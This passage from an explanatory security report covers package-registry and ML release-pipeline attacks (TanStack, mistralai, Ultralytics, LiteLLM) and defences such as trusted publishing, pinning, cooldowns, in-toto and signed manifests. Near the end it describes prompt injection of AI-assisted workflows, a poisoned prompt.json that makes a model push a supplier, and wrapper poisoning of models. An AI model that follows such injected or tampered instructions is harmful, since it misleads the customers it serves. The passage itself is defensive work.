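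According to TanStack's post-mortem, reposted in traeai's *Postmortem*, the attacker proposed a code change that morning from a copy of the repository. A workflow that measures the built library's size ran the proposed code automatically, through the same kind of trigger that had exposed Trivy. The code planted altered files in GitHub's cache, which keeps downloaded packages so that later jobs can reuse them. The attacker then emptied and closed the proposal, but the altered files remained. Almost eight hours later, a maintainer merged someone else's harmless fix, which started the release workflow. That workflow restored the cache, and the attacker's code ran in a job with permission to request identity tokens. The code took a token from the runner's memory and uploaded the packages straight to npm. The workflow's own publishing step never ran because the tests had failed.

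TanStack's experience shows that trusted publishing's tokens can be extracted, although npm's documentation says they "cannot be extracted or reused". A short lifetime does little to protect a token when the thief's code is already running in the same environment.

The packages also carried valid provenance. According to SLSA, the attestations accurately named the repository, the workflow and the build service, so a customer who checked for the expected builder would have accepted them. npm's provenance meets Build Level 2, but only Level 3 requires the platform to isolate builds from each other, which includes preventing one build from planting entries in a cache that another uses. An alert for packages that appear on npm during a failed workflow run is simpler to add and would also have caught this attack. Both runs fit that pattern, so the alert could have gone off within minutes. TanStack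 had no such alert and learned of the attack from an outside researcher about half an hour after the first upload.

An attacker who can commit to the repository without approval doesn't need a poisoned cache, because by default they can edit the publishing workflow and make it start on a different event. The AI company Ultralytics already used trusted publishing when attackers compromised its package in December 2024, and PyPI (2024) found that the first malicious releases came through the company's own workflow.

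### How attackers published mistralai 2.4.6

Within hours of the TanStack compromise, the worm behind it reached Mistral, a French AI company that publishes client libraries for calling its models. Someone uploaded a malicious version 2.4.6 of Mistral's Python library, mistralai, to PyPI shortly after midnight UTC on May 12. When a program on a Linux machine loaded this version, the library started a background process that collected credentials. PyPI removed the release between 03:00 and 04:00 UTC. The worm also published malicious versions of three of Mistral's npm packages, but these referred to a missing file and did nothing.

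Mistral's normal release pipeline used trusted publishing, but the attacker bypassed it. GitLab's *Malicious dropper in mistralai 2.4.6 PyPI package* (2026) reports that the repository has no tag, commit or release workflow run for version 2.4.6. Without a workflow run, there would have been no job for which GitHub could issue an identity token, so the exchange described above probably never happened.

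The upload must have used some other credential. Mistral (2026) closed its investigation on May 14 after finding that an affected developer device was involved and that the company's infrastructure was not, but its advisory doesn't identify the credential. Either an old upload token on that device or a token the attacker created after getting into a maintainer's account would fit the evidence. In both cases, PyPI still accepted uploads from outside the workflow.

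This can happen at any company that adopts trusted publishing and leaves its old tokens in place. Registering a trusted publisher on PyPI doesn't cancel existing tokens, and npm accepts both methods by default. npm's documentation recommends setting up the trusted publisher, checking that it works, then turning on a package setting that disallows tokens and revoking the old ones. A team under pressure can easily stop after the second step, because releases already work.

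Trusted publishing did leave a useful clue, because legitimate releases from a workflow can carry attestations and a version without them stands out. PyPI points to this as a signal for users. Another clue was that mistralai 2.4.6 had no GitHub release. In March, Willison noticed that the malicious versions of LiteLLM and of Axios, a popular JavaScript library, also lacked one. Neither clue stops an installation unless the customer's software checks for it.

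### Controls around the exchange

PyPI's rule of thumb is that anyone you wouldn't trust with an upload token shouldn't be able to start the trusted workflow. Most of the companion controls apply this rule.

PyPI recommends a publishing job that only fetches the finished package from a separate build job and uploads it. Aldine would run its tests, scans and build in jobs without permission to request an identity token, so a malicious test tool could search its runner and find no way to publish. Running each stage in a separate environment reduces Aldine's 12 stage-secret pairs to 3, and trusted publishing then removes the stored secret from the PyPI pair.

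Isolating the publishing job protects its token better than it protects the package, because a malicious library in the build job can still alter the file that the publishing job uploads. A shared cache can also connect jobs that look separate. TanStack's maintainers had tried to give the job that ran outsiders' code read-only permissions, but GitHub's cache uses its own internal token, so the job could still write to the cache. npm's sample workflow now disables caching in release builds.

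**Separate repositories for testing and release.** GitHub keeps a separate cache for each repository, so a change proposed to Aldine's development repository could not poison the cache of a separate release repository. The split also means fewer people can edit the publishing workflow. Aldine's forty developers could keep merging code every day while only three people had access to the release repository.

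A GitHub environment can require a named reviewer to approve a job before it runs. If PyPI's trusted publisher also requires that environment, a job that skips the approval gets no upload token. But the reviewer has to know what to check. A reviewer at TanStack would have seen a legitimate fix by a known contributor and might well have approved it, because the malicious code was in the cache.

npm's staged publishing puts the approval after the upload instead. The workflow sends the package to a queue, and a maintainer releases it from there. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) announced this on May 22, eleven days after the TanStack attack. A project can restrict its trusted publisher to staging, in which case npm rejects direct uploads from the workflow. TanStack's 84 malicious versions would then have waited in the queue for a person to approve them.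 Since September, maintainers have also had to wait for npm's malware scan before approving a staged package, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

**Hardware-backed approval.** An attacker who can log in as the reviewer can give the approval. A fake website can ask her for a six-digit code and pass it on to the real one. A hardware key signs a challenge tied to the real site's address, so the fake site gets nothing it can use. GitHub advises npm maintainers to prefer WebAuthn, the standard behind such keys, over one-time codes, as Datadog Security Labs explains. At PyPI, just over half of active users had a phishing-resistant second factor at the end of 2025. A single reviewer can still make a mistake or lose control of her machine. In Adventures in Nodeland, a maintainer proposes requiring a second maintainer's approval for the top 0.1% of npm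 packages by downloads.

Credentials for people and agents should have narrow scopes. Jobs that install private packages need a token that can read them, and npm advises making it read-only. Permission to request identity tokens should go to one job instead of the whole workflow. A publisher's scope can also be too broad. PyPI's upload token works for every project that registered the same publisher, and at TanStack one workflow could publish 42 packages. Aldine could give a coding agent a token that can propose changes but can't merge them, edit workflow files or create the version tags that start a release.

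Few companies know how long it takes them to revoke all the access an intruder might hold. In a drill, Aldine's engineers would pretend that the release machine was compromised, revoke its access and time how long it took to publish again. They would need to include trusted publishers in the drill. PyPI registers these to projects, so removing a departing employee from a project leaves any publisher she set up in place. On npm, nobody can edit an existing publisher's details, and a new one expires if it doesn't publish successfully within two days.

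Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, had to do this in response to the TanStack attack, which hit the company on May 11. Its staff at first believed their response had succeeded, but the attack became a ransom incident. Mandiant, which began its investigation on June 1, found no evidence that the attacker had tampered with the code Grafana Labs delivers to users.

### LiteLLM's redesign in spring 2026

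LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline after the March theft. The new version, which Dholakia describes in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, combines many of these controls.

| Control | What LiteLLM announced |
|---|---|
| Separate environments | Security scans and unit tests run in isolation |
| Separate repositories | One for validation, another for release |
| Short-lived publishing token | Trusted publishing for PyPI |
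| Narrower access | Limits on what each package can reach, and fewer secrets in environment variables |
| Required reviewer for publishing | Not mentioned |
| Hardware-backed approval | Not mentioned |
| Revocation drill | Not mentioned |

The first three rows address the shared environment and the static PyPI secret that the company had blamed in March. *April Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaffer) reports that the company had only begun to move its stages into isolated environments, although the changes made so far were already part of the release workflow. Another new rule allowed only an internal staging branch to send code to the main branch, and proposals to that staging branch had to pass a set of tests. This rule controls code quality but doesn't require anyone to approve a publication.

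The announcement describes trusted publishing for only one of the old pipeline's three destinations, PyPI. For container images, LiteLLM relied on signatures and on Docker tags that nobody can move after release. It planned to add the same tag protection to GitHub's registry, and to add provenance. An immutable tag stops a thief from replacing an old image, but not from publishing a new one. The signing key was a stored secret until keyless signing replaced it in November 2026.

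The redesign offered less protection against an attacker who could get the release pipeline itself to publish a malicious version. According to LiteLLM, the pipeline built, signed and published one on October 21.

### Adoption and the reasons for holding back

Trusted publishing has grown quickly on PyPI from a small base. PyPI's *Trusted Publishing is popular, now for GitLab Self-Managed and Organizations* (2025) reports that trusted publishers accounted for about 10% of the 241,000 files uploaded in February 2024 and over 25% of the 377,000 uploaded in October 2025, a rise from roughly 24,000 files a month to more than 94,000. By the end of 2025, over 50,000 projects used the method and 17% of the year's uploads had an attestation (PyPI, 2025). Those projects are a minority, since PyPI gained 130,000 projects in 2025 alone, but they may publish more often than average because projects with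 automated releases tend to do so.

The data for npm are weaker. Commit's *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing* examined the 27 most-downloaded packages in May 2026 and found that about half didn't use trusted publishing. The sample is tiny, and Commit sells package scores. Its method also relies on provenance records, which npm doesn't generate for packages published from CircleCI or private repositories, so it could miss some packages that use trusted publishing. In August, InfoQ (2026) still described trusted and staged publishing as opt-in and unevenly adopted, while the protections GitHub applies automatically are more modest.

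Some projects can't use trusted publishing because their CI/CD provider isn't supported. PyPI's incident report on the March attack lists GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud Build and ActiveState as supported providers. LiteLLM ran its pipeline on CircleCI, so it couldn't simply have switched on trusted publishing for PyPI. npm added CircleCI in April 2026, and GitHub's *npm trusted publishing now supports CircleCI* (2026) estimates that npm's supported providers cover a large majority of its publishers. npm's version still excludes companies that run jobs on their own machines.

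Others kept a token because the method covered only part of their work. Until September 3, 2026, an npm package could have only one trusted publisher. A project that released stable versions from one workflow and test versions from another had to either combine the workflows awkwardly or keep a long-lived token for the second. Packages can now have up to ten trusted publishers.

Setup has also been tedious for people who maintain hundreds of packages. They had to configure each npm package separately until February, when GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) announced a command that configures many at once. npm also doesn't verify the repository or workflow name when a maintainer saves it, so a mistake as small as a wrong capital letter produces an error only when she tries to publish.

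Some maintainers object to depending on large providers. A participant in the Python forum discussion *New OIDC providers for Trusted Publishing* wanted to leave GitHub, and said he would rather take personal responsibility for a token than rely on a CI company to vouch for him. A carefully guarded token can be reasonable for one person with one package, but it is harder to justify for a company whose pipeline exposes the token to every scanner and test tool.

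The OpenJS Foundation, which hosts many widely used JavaScript projects, raised the most serious objection. In late 2025, its *Publishing More Securely on npm* advised maintainers of critical packages to wait before switching. The foundation considered it safest to publish from a maintainer's own computer, with a strong second factor and no login token left behind. Its reasons included the lack of enforced two-factor approval, the slow setup, and the risk that token uploads could continue after a package had switched. GitHub has since added staged publishing and bulk setup, which address much of the criticism, but projects still have to turn on staging and turn off the old tokens themselves.

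## Unmanaged release steps

Trusted publishing identifies the workflow that uploaded a package, but not everything that shaped the package beforehand. An engineer may have prepared a file on her laptop, or the workflow may have run a tool whose code changed that morning. Both steps are unmanaged, meaning that they lack at least one of four things: a definition in the pipeline, fixed content, a review or a log entry. If Aldine defined, reviewed and logged a build step that ran a different version of a tool every night, the step would still be unmanaged because its content wouldn't be fixed.

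The table sorts unmanaged steps by what is missing, using examples from Tern 2's release.

| Kind of step | What goes in | What comes out | What no record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done by hand: conversion on a workstation | The approved checkpoint | New weight files, uploaded under the engineer's name | Which code ran, and what else on the machine could have altered the files |
| Code that can change: a build tool named by a tag | The source code and whatever the tag points to that day | A package or image | Whether anyone reviewed that day's version of the tool |
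| Run by an outside service: format conversion | A model file | The same model in another format, supposedly | What code the service was running, and whether the weights are unchanged |
| Open to outsiders: tests of proposed changes, shared caches | A stranger's code or text | A test result, and perhaps altered files that later jobs reuse | Whose input reached the release |

### Work done by hand

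The engineer who converted Tern 2 worked in a notebook, an interactive document in which programmers run pieces of code one at a time and in any order. The saved notebook contains the code but doesn't reliably show which pieces she ran or what she changed between runs. The registry logged her account and the time of the upload. If a malicious package on her workstation had altered the weights during the conversion, the log entry would look the same.

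Public hubs have the same gap. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) points out that nothing on a hub shows whether an uploaded model matches what its makers intended during training.

Manual work is normal in machine learning. In *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a 2024 Google paper, Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues write that training is often a series of improvised steps across several systems, with no central configuration that records them. They treat each saved checkpoint and each quantized copy as a new artifact that needs its own provenance. By that standard, Aldine is missing at least two records, one for the choice of checkpoint and one for the 35-gigabyte conversion.

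### Code that changes after review

A workflow usually refers to the tools it runs by a tag such as "v4", which can later point to different code, as Trivy's tags did. Reviewing the workflow file again wouldn't reveal the change, because the file stays the same.

The malicious code may not exist at the time of review, in which case even a careful reviewer could not find it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) recounts a demonstration by the security company SafeDep in which a harmless script requested a package without specifying a version. At the time of review, the package was either harmless or not yet published. The attacker could publish a malicious version later, and the script would install it on its next run.

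According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), a GitHub workflow in its process for signing Mac applications downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a JavaScript library, on March 31, 2026. The workflow had access to the certificate that macOS uses to recognise OpenAI's applications, including ChatGPT Desktop and Codex. Anyone who stole the certificate could have signed malware to make it look like an OpenAI product.

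OpenAI concluded that the malware probably didn't obtain the certificate, partly because of the order in which the job ran the malware and loaded the certificate. The company replaced the certificate anyway and gave Mac users until May 8 to update. It said the root cause was a misconfigured workflow. The workflow referenced an action (a reusable workflow component) by a floating tag instead of a commit digest, and the company had set no minimum age for new packages.

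Pinning an action to a commit digest fixes the action's own code, but the action can still install the newest version of an npm package such as Axios each time it runs. To prevent that, OpenAI would have needed a minimum age for new packages or a fixed list of package versions.

### Conversion by an outside service

Hugging Face runs a free service that converts PyTorch model files, which can run code when loaded, into Safetensors, a format that stores only weights. Anyone could enter the name of any public repository on the site. The service loaded the model, converted it, and proposed the new file to the repository's owner through an official bot account.

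In February 2024, the security company HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed that an attacker could take over the service with a model file. HiddenLayer's researchers submitted a model containing their own code, which ran on the live service. The service kept the bot's token in the same environment, and code running there could contact outside servers. One safeguard compared the sizes of the old and new files, but the model's code ran first and could disable it. With the token, an attacker could have proposed changes to any repository on the site in the bot's name.

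The researchers also found that malicious code could stay in the service and alter the models of later users. They demonstrated this on their own imitation of the service, so it is less certain than their other findings. They say they didn't leak the token.

The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, and both Microsoft and Google had accepted some. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in the Google model it examined, which users had downloaded 3.8 million times in the previous month. Still, an owner who received a proposal had little besides the bot's name to judge it by, since nobody can read a weight file to see whether it has changed.

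Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), a review of the Safetensors library, had already reported code execution in the PyTorch conversion utility. The hosted service took its conversion script from the same project. On the command line, the script shows a safety warning that the user has to override, but the web version ran the conversion without a warning.

It is unclear what Hugging Face fixed. HiddenLayer contacted the company before publishing to give it a chance to shut down the service or add safeguards. The service was still running in March 2026. Its code repository, *safetensors/convert*, lists a change to the conversion script about two months earlier, but the label, "Update convert.py", doesn't indicate whether the models being loaded can still access the token.

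Aldine can avoid depending on such a service by converting models itself, in an isolated job without credentials. A simple change of format should leave every weight the same, so a second job can compare the old and new weights one by one. This comparison doesn't work for quantization, which changes the weights on purpose.

### Steps that outsiders can trigger or feed

Between December 4 and 7, 2024, an attacker published four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a Python package for image-recognition models. These versions installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines, and they were available for more than 12 hours (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024, *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*).

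The attack on Ultralytics came in two rounds, according to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024). In the first, the attacker targeted the GitHub cache that the build used. The workflow packaged the malicious code with the real code and released the result through trusted publishing. The attestations correctly named Ultralytics' workflow but didn't show who had supplied the cached files.

The attestations did help by showing that the first malicious packages had come through the workflow, so the investigators did not have to look for a stolen token. The malicious code must have entered through the source repository or during the build, and they later traced it to the cache.

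For the second round, the attacker used an ordinary PyPI token that the workflow could still read. PyPI suggests it was left over from before Ultralytics adopted trusted publishing. The releases had no attestations and no matching activity in the source repository, so investigators could tell them apart. Cleaning the cache would not have stopped these releases. PyPI concluded that it could look for tokens that go unused while a project keeps releasing through trusted publishing, since the owner can probably revoke them.

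PyPI advised publishers to avoid both shared caches in release builds and triggers that run outsiders' proposed changes with the repository's own privileges. TanStack still had both problems seventeen months later.

Outsiders can also influence some workflows with ordinary text. An AI-assisted action that reads strangers' bug reports is open to prompt injection, which is especially dangerous if the action also has a token that can change the repository. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) found 13,392 public workflows that use at least one AI-assisted action, whether or not they are vulnerable.

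### How common the faults are

*Inside the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the security vendor Mitiga, provides the largest count specific to machine learning. It analysed the workflow files of 10,000 public AI and machine-learning repositories.

| Fault | Share of repositories |
|---|---|
| Outside actions not pinned to a full commit digest | 68.4% |
| GitHub token with more permissions than the workflow needs | 42.7% |
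| Outsiders' text inserted directly into commands | 34.1% |
| Triggers that can run outsiders' code with high privileges | 27.2% |
| Secrets written into files or exposed in logs | 22.8% |

Mitiga also found that 70% of the repositories had at least one critical or high-severity problem. A similar share had unpinned actions, so the 70% figure may largely reflect actions referenced by tag, which become dangerous only if someone compromises the action's owner. A workflow that inserts a stranger's text into a command is a more immediate problem, because the stranger can exploit it without compromising anyone else first. Mitiga chose repositories by topic labels such as "pytorch", so the sample isn't limited to projects that publish releases.

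Academic studies of software in general also find that few projects follow the recommended practices. Kubo, Kanei and colleagues, in *Action Required*, examined 338,812 public repositories and found that adoption of five security practices ranged from 0.6% to 52.9%. They also surveyed over 100 developers and found that up to 71.6% of those who hadn't adopted a given practice didn't know it existed. Others thought it didn't apply to them or worried about the upkeep. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025), based on 27,863 workflows, attributes poor compliance more to permissive default settings than to individual carelessness.

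The exact percentages depend on the scanner. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) ran several scanners on the same 2,722 workflows and found major differences in the number and type of weaknesses they reported. A company that relies on one scanner can therefore miss weaknesses that another would find.

The tools that run machine-learning pipelines also have security flaws. Rahman, Skjellum and Zhang, in *An Exploratory Study of Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Deployment Projects*, collected 149 known vulnerabilities in 12 open-source deployment tools and rated 68 of them high or critical. In 62.4% of cases the consequence was unauthorised access, which can let an outsider start a deployment. These figures count flaws in the tools, not unmanaged steps.

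None of these studies measures work done by hand. A scanner reads workflow files, and a conversion on someone's laptop doesn't create one.

### Listing every step

A company can't manage steps it doesn't know about, so the first fix is an inventory. The easiest way to build one is to start with the files that users receive and work backwards. For each file, Aldine's engineers would write down which step produced it, what that step read, where the step's code came from, who could start it and which credential it used. They would then do the same for each input until they reached the training job or an outside supplier.

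The entry for the 4-bit weights might be, "Converted from checkpoint 9f2c… in a notebook on an engineer's workstation, with an unrecorded version of the conversion library, using her personal credential." Writing this down makes the problems obvious. The engineers could then move the conversion to a runner, with a script reviewed by a colleague and a credential that can only read one checkpoint and write one output.

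People forget steps, so the engineers need to check the inventory against logs. If an account uploaded a file to the registry in the past three months and no listed step uses that account, the engineers have found a step they missed. Chaudhuri and colleagues compare several ways of collecting such records. Adding logging to the libraries that read and write models gives clear records, but misses programs that don't use those libraries. Storage logs cover every access, but it is often hard to tell which model a low-level entry refers to. The most complete method is to run each job in a sandbox that blocks access to any file the job hasn't declared, but a company has to require this of every team.

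The inventory should list release steps and leave individual packages to automated tools. Chainguard's *The maturity gap in ML pipeline infrastructure* (2026) counted 269 packages and 1,035 executable programs in one PyTorch container image in January 2026. Chainguard sells slimmer images, so it has an interest in showing that other images are large, but no team would keep a list that long up to date by hand.

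Good defaults help people who don't know about the risk. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, Google's internal build service signs its builds and records their provenance automatically, so developers don't have to change how they work.

### Pinning to a digest

Pinning makes a step run the same code each time. How well it works depends on what the name refers to.

| How a workflow names a dependency | What an attacker with the supplier's account can do |
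|---|---|
| "latest", or no version | Publish a new version, which the next run installs |
| A version tag on GitHub | Move the tag to malicious code |
| An exact version on PyPI | Add another file to the release while it is less than 14 days old |
| A digest | Nothing, because different content has a different digest |

For a GitHub action, the digest is the full 40-character identifier of a commit. For Python packages, it is a checksum in a lock file, which lists every package an application installs, including those that other packages require. PyPI warns that the common command "pip freeze" doesn't create a lock file, because it records versions without checksums.

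The 14-day limit in the table is recent. PyPI used to accept new files for a release of any age, so anyone who stole a publishing token could have added a malicious file to a version that people had trusted for years. Larson writes that PyPI knows of no such attack and introduced the limit as a precaution.

PyPI estimated that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs were unpinned during the March 2026 attack, which suggests that many users of AI software don't pin versions at all.

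The estimate compares downloads during the attack with LiteLLM's weekly average, so it assumes a steady rate of installs. The attack happened on a Tuesday during European working hours, when installs may be above that average. If so, the unpinned share was lower than estimated. The figure also counts downloads rather than people, and a single CI/CD system can download a package hundreds of times a day.

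A pinned dependency doesn't receive fixes until someone updates the digest, and each update is a new chance to let in malicious code. Bots such as GitHub's Dependabot propose these updates automatically. If a bot proposes a malicious version ten minutes after its release and the project merges it without review, pinning provides very little protection.

### Waiting before accepting new versions

A waiting period, or cooldown, makes the installer or update bot ignore any version younger than a set age. PyPI uses three days as its example. The malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for about two and a half hours, of Telnyx for 3 hours 42 minutes, and of Ultralytics for more than 12 hours, so an installer with a three-day wait would have skipped all of them.

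Waiting three days to install a new version helps only if someone finds the malware in that time. Researchers who scan new packages don't need anyone to install them first, but the LiteLLM attack was discovered because the malware crashed the machines of people who had installed it. If everyone had waited three days, nobody would have seen that crash until the fourth day. In practice, many people will keep installing new versions immediately, and those who wait will benefit when the early installers run into malware first.

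A waiting period also doesn't protect against moved tags, because it applies to new versions, and an attacker who points an old tag at new code hasn't published one. Aldine therefore needs both digests for the code it already uses and a waiting period for updates.

**Adoption.** The update bot Renovate introduced a waiting period in 2019, originally to prevent broken builds, because npm lets authors withdraw a package within 72 hours. Dependabot added its own in July 2025 as a security feature. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that use Dependabot and found that 135 (9%) had adopted the feature by the end of April 2026. Most chose seven days, and none of the 135 had dropped it entirely.

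Warnings from automated tools seem to work. Of the 75 adoptions for which security was the only stated reason, 43 followed a warning from a tool that checks configuration files. This fits the finding by Kubo and colleagues that many developers don't know about the available protections. Configuration mistakes can go unnoticed. Tanaka and colleagues found one repository that had set a four-day wait under the wrong name, so Dependabot ignored the setting.

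After the Axios incident, OpenAI began setting minimum package ages across the company, but it had not finished when the TanStack malware appeared in May. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that two employees' devices didn't yet have the new settings. The malware reached internal code repositories that those employees could access and stole some credentials. The repositories contained signing certificates, so OpenAI had to replace its certificates for the second time in two months. An inventory limited to CI/CD workflows would have left out both devices.

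A waiting period delays urgent security fixes along with malicious updates. To limit the harm, Dependabot and Renovate skip the wait for security updates by default, as PyPI notes. Users of Python's installers can override the wait for a single package.

The exception applies only once someone publishes a security advisory, which can be days after the fix. Suppose a library releases a fix on June 1 and publishes the advisory on June 6. A project that installs every release immediately gets the fix on June 1. A project with a seven-day wait gets it five days later, when the advisory triggers the exception. If the advisory came out on June 20, the second project would get the fix on June 8 as an ordinary update. The added delay is the waiting period or the time until the advisory, whichever is shorter.

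*A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), which covers Java packages, found that many projects adopt security releases very late even when they use Dependabot. Most of the delay came before the bot opened a proposal. In one group of 31 proposals, Dependabot opened nine before the vulnerability became public, but the projects adopted the fix only afterwards. For a project that updates its libraries every few months, a seven-day wait makes little difference. The wait matters more for software that attackers can reach over the internet, such as Aldine's serving program. For such software, Aldine would need to watch for advisories and override the wait by hand.

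### A worked in-toto layout

Pinning locks the code that each step runs, but it doesn't show that one step received the files that the previous step produced. in-toto, an open-source framework, can check this. The project owner signs a layout, a file that lists the steps, who may carry out each one, and which files may go in and come out. Whoever carries out a step signs a link file, which records the command and the digests of the inputs and outputs.

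In the official example, in-toto's *Layout Creation Example*, one person fetches and edits some code and another packages it. The same approach works for Tern 2's weights, treated here as a single file. The digests in the last column come from the link files.

| Step | Who may sign | Permitted input | Permitted output | Recorded digests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select | The researcher | Not restricted | The weights | Output 9f2c… |
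| Convert | The conversion service | The output of Select | The 4-bit weights | Input 9f2c…, output e61a… |
| Package | The release service | The output of Convert | The release archive | Input e61a…, output 70bd… |

Each set of rules ends by forbidding all other files. in-toto recommends this because it otherwise accepts any file that no rule mentions.

Before publication, a verifier does the following:

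1. It checks that Aldine's release manager signed the layout and that the layout hasn't expired. The official example uses a limit of four months.
2. It looks for a link file for each step, signed by someone the layout authorises.
3. It compares the digests. The input of Convert has to match the output of Select, and the input of Package has to match the output of Convert.
4. It unpacks the release archive and checks that the contents match what the release service put in.

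Suppose the engineer finds a small error, repeats the conversion on her workstation and gives the new file to the release service. The new file has the digest 5c07…, which the Package link lists as its input. Verification fails because the Convert link still lists e61a… as its output. She can't fix this by signing a new Convert link herself, because the layout accepts only the conversion service's signature.

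Aldine tested only the original weights, a gap it can also fix with the layout. A fourth step, Evaluate, could require the output of Convert as its input. The release would then fail verification unless the evaluation service had tested the 4-bit version.

The layout wouldn't detect a malicious library inside the conversion service. The service would record the correct input, produce altered weights and sign their digest, so everything would match. Running a different command might not stop the release either, since in-toto generally only warns when the recorded command differs from the expected one. Anyone who steals the release manager's key can write a new layout, so in-toto recommends having several owners sign the layout.

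Few teams have tools that already do this kind of checking. In early 2026, Chainguard found that the frameworks that move models between pipeline stages still didn't encourage signing the models along the way.

### What each SLSA level would expose

An in-toto layout covers a company's whole chain of steps, while SLSA's build levels rate how much a user can trust the record of a single build. The requirements below come from SLSA's *Build* track, and the last two columns apply them to the unmanaged steps described above.

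| Level | What it requires | What it would expose or prevent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | A consistent build process, with automatic provenance naming the builder, the process and the main inputs | Honest mistakes, such as building from code that isn't in the official repository | Anyone willing to forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted build platform that generates and signs the provenance, and users who check it | Files from a laptop or an outside converter, which would lack the platform's signature | Altered caches and tools that changed overnight |
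| 3 | A platform that also keeps builds from influencing each other and keeps its signing key away from the build steps | Cache poisoning between builds, as at Ultralytics and TanStack | A malicious package that the build downloads in the normal way |

Level 2 would make the biggest difference to Aldine's manual conversion, but only if the registry rejected any weights without provenance from the company's build platform. The engineer's upload would then fail, and she would have to use the managed route.

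No level of provenance would have kept Axios out of OpenAI's signing workflow. Provenance has to identify a build's main inputs, which may not include a package that a tool installs partway through. Even a complete list would only have helped the company find the affected build afterwards. Pinning package versions and waiting before installing new releases prevent this kind of attack.

SLSA recommends Level 3 for most software releases but acknowledges that existing build platforms usually need significant changes to reach it.

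### Where training doesn't fit

Both systems are built for steps with a clear beginning and end, such as conversion and packaging. A training run can last months, and people intervene during it. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that many training libraries let engineers add data or code to a job that is already running. A link file that records the inputs at the start and the weights at the end would miss those additions. Training also relies on specialised hardware that is difficult to isolate, which makes Level 3 even harder to achieve.

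Long training runs stop and restart from saved checkpoints, so an attacker who can alter a checkpoint can alter the final model. Chaudhuri and colleagues prefer signing every checkpoint when several teams share the training environment. Their signing library leaves this off by default because it can slow training. If Tern 2 trained for 60 days and saved 140 gigabytes every four hours, Aldine would have to compute digests for 360 checkpoints, or about 50 terabytes of data.

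Training results are also hard to repeat. A sceptical user can sometimes rebuild ordinary software from its source code and check that the digest matches. Repeating a training run would cost as much as the first one and would probably produce slightly different weights, so the digests wouldn't match even without tampering. Users therefore have to trust the training platform's own record. In 2024 Google was working on signed provenance that ties each model to the service account that trained it, and was exploring whether its existing data-access logs could supply the list of training data.

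Conversion is much easier to check. It takes minutes or hours, so Aldine can run it on two separate machines and compare the digests, provided the conversion tool always produces the same output from the same input.

Choosing the checkpoint is a human decision that no script can reproduce. in-toto can still record it, because it has a tool for steps that don't consist of a single command. Aldine could add a Train step to the layout, signed by the training service, and require the file in Select to match one of its outputs. The researcher could then choose any checkpoint from the official run but couldn't substitute a file from elsewhere. Her link file wouldn't record why she chose that checkpoint. If she knowingly picked one with a dangerous flaw, every digest and signature would still be correct, and only a release gate that tests the model's behaviour could catch the flaw.

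## Checking that model files are the ones approved

Aldine can use its in-toto layout to verify that the release service packaged the right 4-bit weights. The files then pass through a registry, a storage bucket and a network before a server loads them, and an attacker could change them at any of those points. Aldine therefore needs a final check that compares the files on the server with those the release manager approved.

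### Building the check

Aldine does the first three steps once per release. Its servers do the last two every time they load the model.

1. Compute a digest of every file in the model directory.
2. List each file's path and digest in one file, the manifest.
3. Sign the manifest.
4. Before loading the model, verify the signature and the signer's identity.
5. Compute the digests again and compare them with the manifest. If any file differs, is missing or isn't on the list, refuse to load the model.

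Suppose the directory for Tern 2 contains eight weight files, a tokenizer, a serving script and a configuration file, prompt.json, which holds the instructions that the serving program puts before each customer's question. An attacker gets write access to the storage bucket and adds a sentence to prompt.json telling the model to recommend a particular supplier.

| File | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest on the server | Result |
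|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weight files | 41be…, a90c… and six more | The same eight | Match |
| tokenizer.json | c802… | c802… | Match |
| serve.py | 1d6f… | 1d6f… | Match |
| prompt.json | 77d1… | 0fa9… | Mismatch |

One of the eleven digests does not match, so the server does not start. If Aldine's manifest had covered only the weights, every digest would have matched and customers would have received the supplier's advertising.

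Signing one manifest also protects the combination of files. If Aldine signed each file separately, an attacker could replace Tern 2's prompt.json with the one from Tern 1, which has a genuine signature. Every file would pass the check, even though nobody had tested that prompt with Tern 2.

Extra files in the directory also matter, because some programs load whatever they find there. IBM signs models in its Granite family, and IBM's *Signature verification* tells users to make sure they haven't added, removed or modified any files before they run the check. Its sample command skips the folder where Git keeps its records. The check doesn't cover files in a skipped folder, so a server shouldn't load anything from it. IBM also reminds users to download the large weight files first. Git can leave small placeholders in their place, which would make the check fail even without an attack.

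The signature matters because an attacker who can edit prompt.json can usually also edit an unsigned manifest stored beside it. Storing the digests elsewhere is another solution. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), published by the NSA with other US agencies and partners in four countries, advises companies to hash every release of a model and its surrounding system, and to store the digests in a secure vault or a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for secrets. It also recommends using digital signatures and checksums to confirm where each artifact came from, and scanning continuously for tampering after deployment.

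### Configuration files and wrappers

The prompt.json example is invented, but Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) tested a more elaborate version in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*. They changed the behaviour of 15 models, without changing the weights, by altering the wrapper (the code that builds the prompt and edits the model's answer before the user sees it) and the metadata (the configuration files that the wrapper reads).

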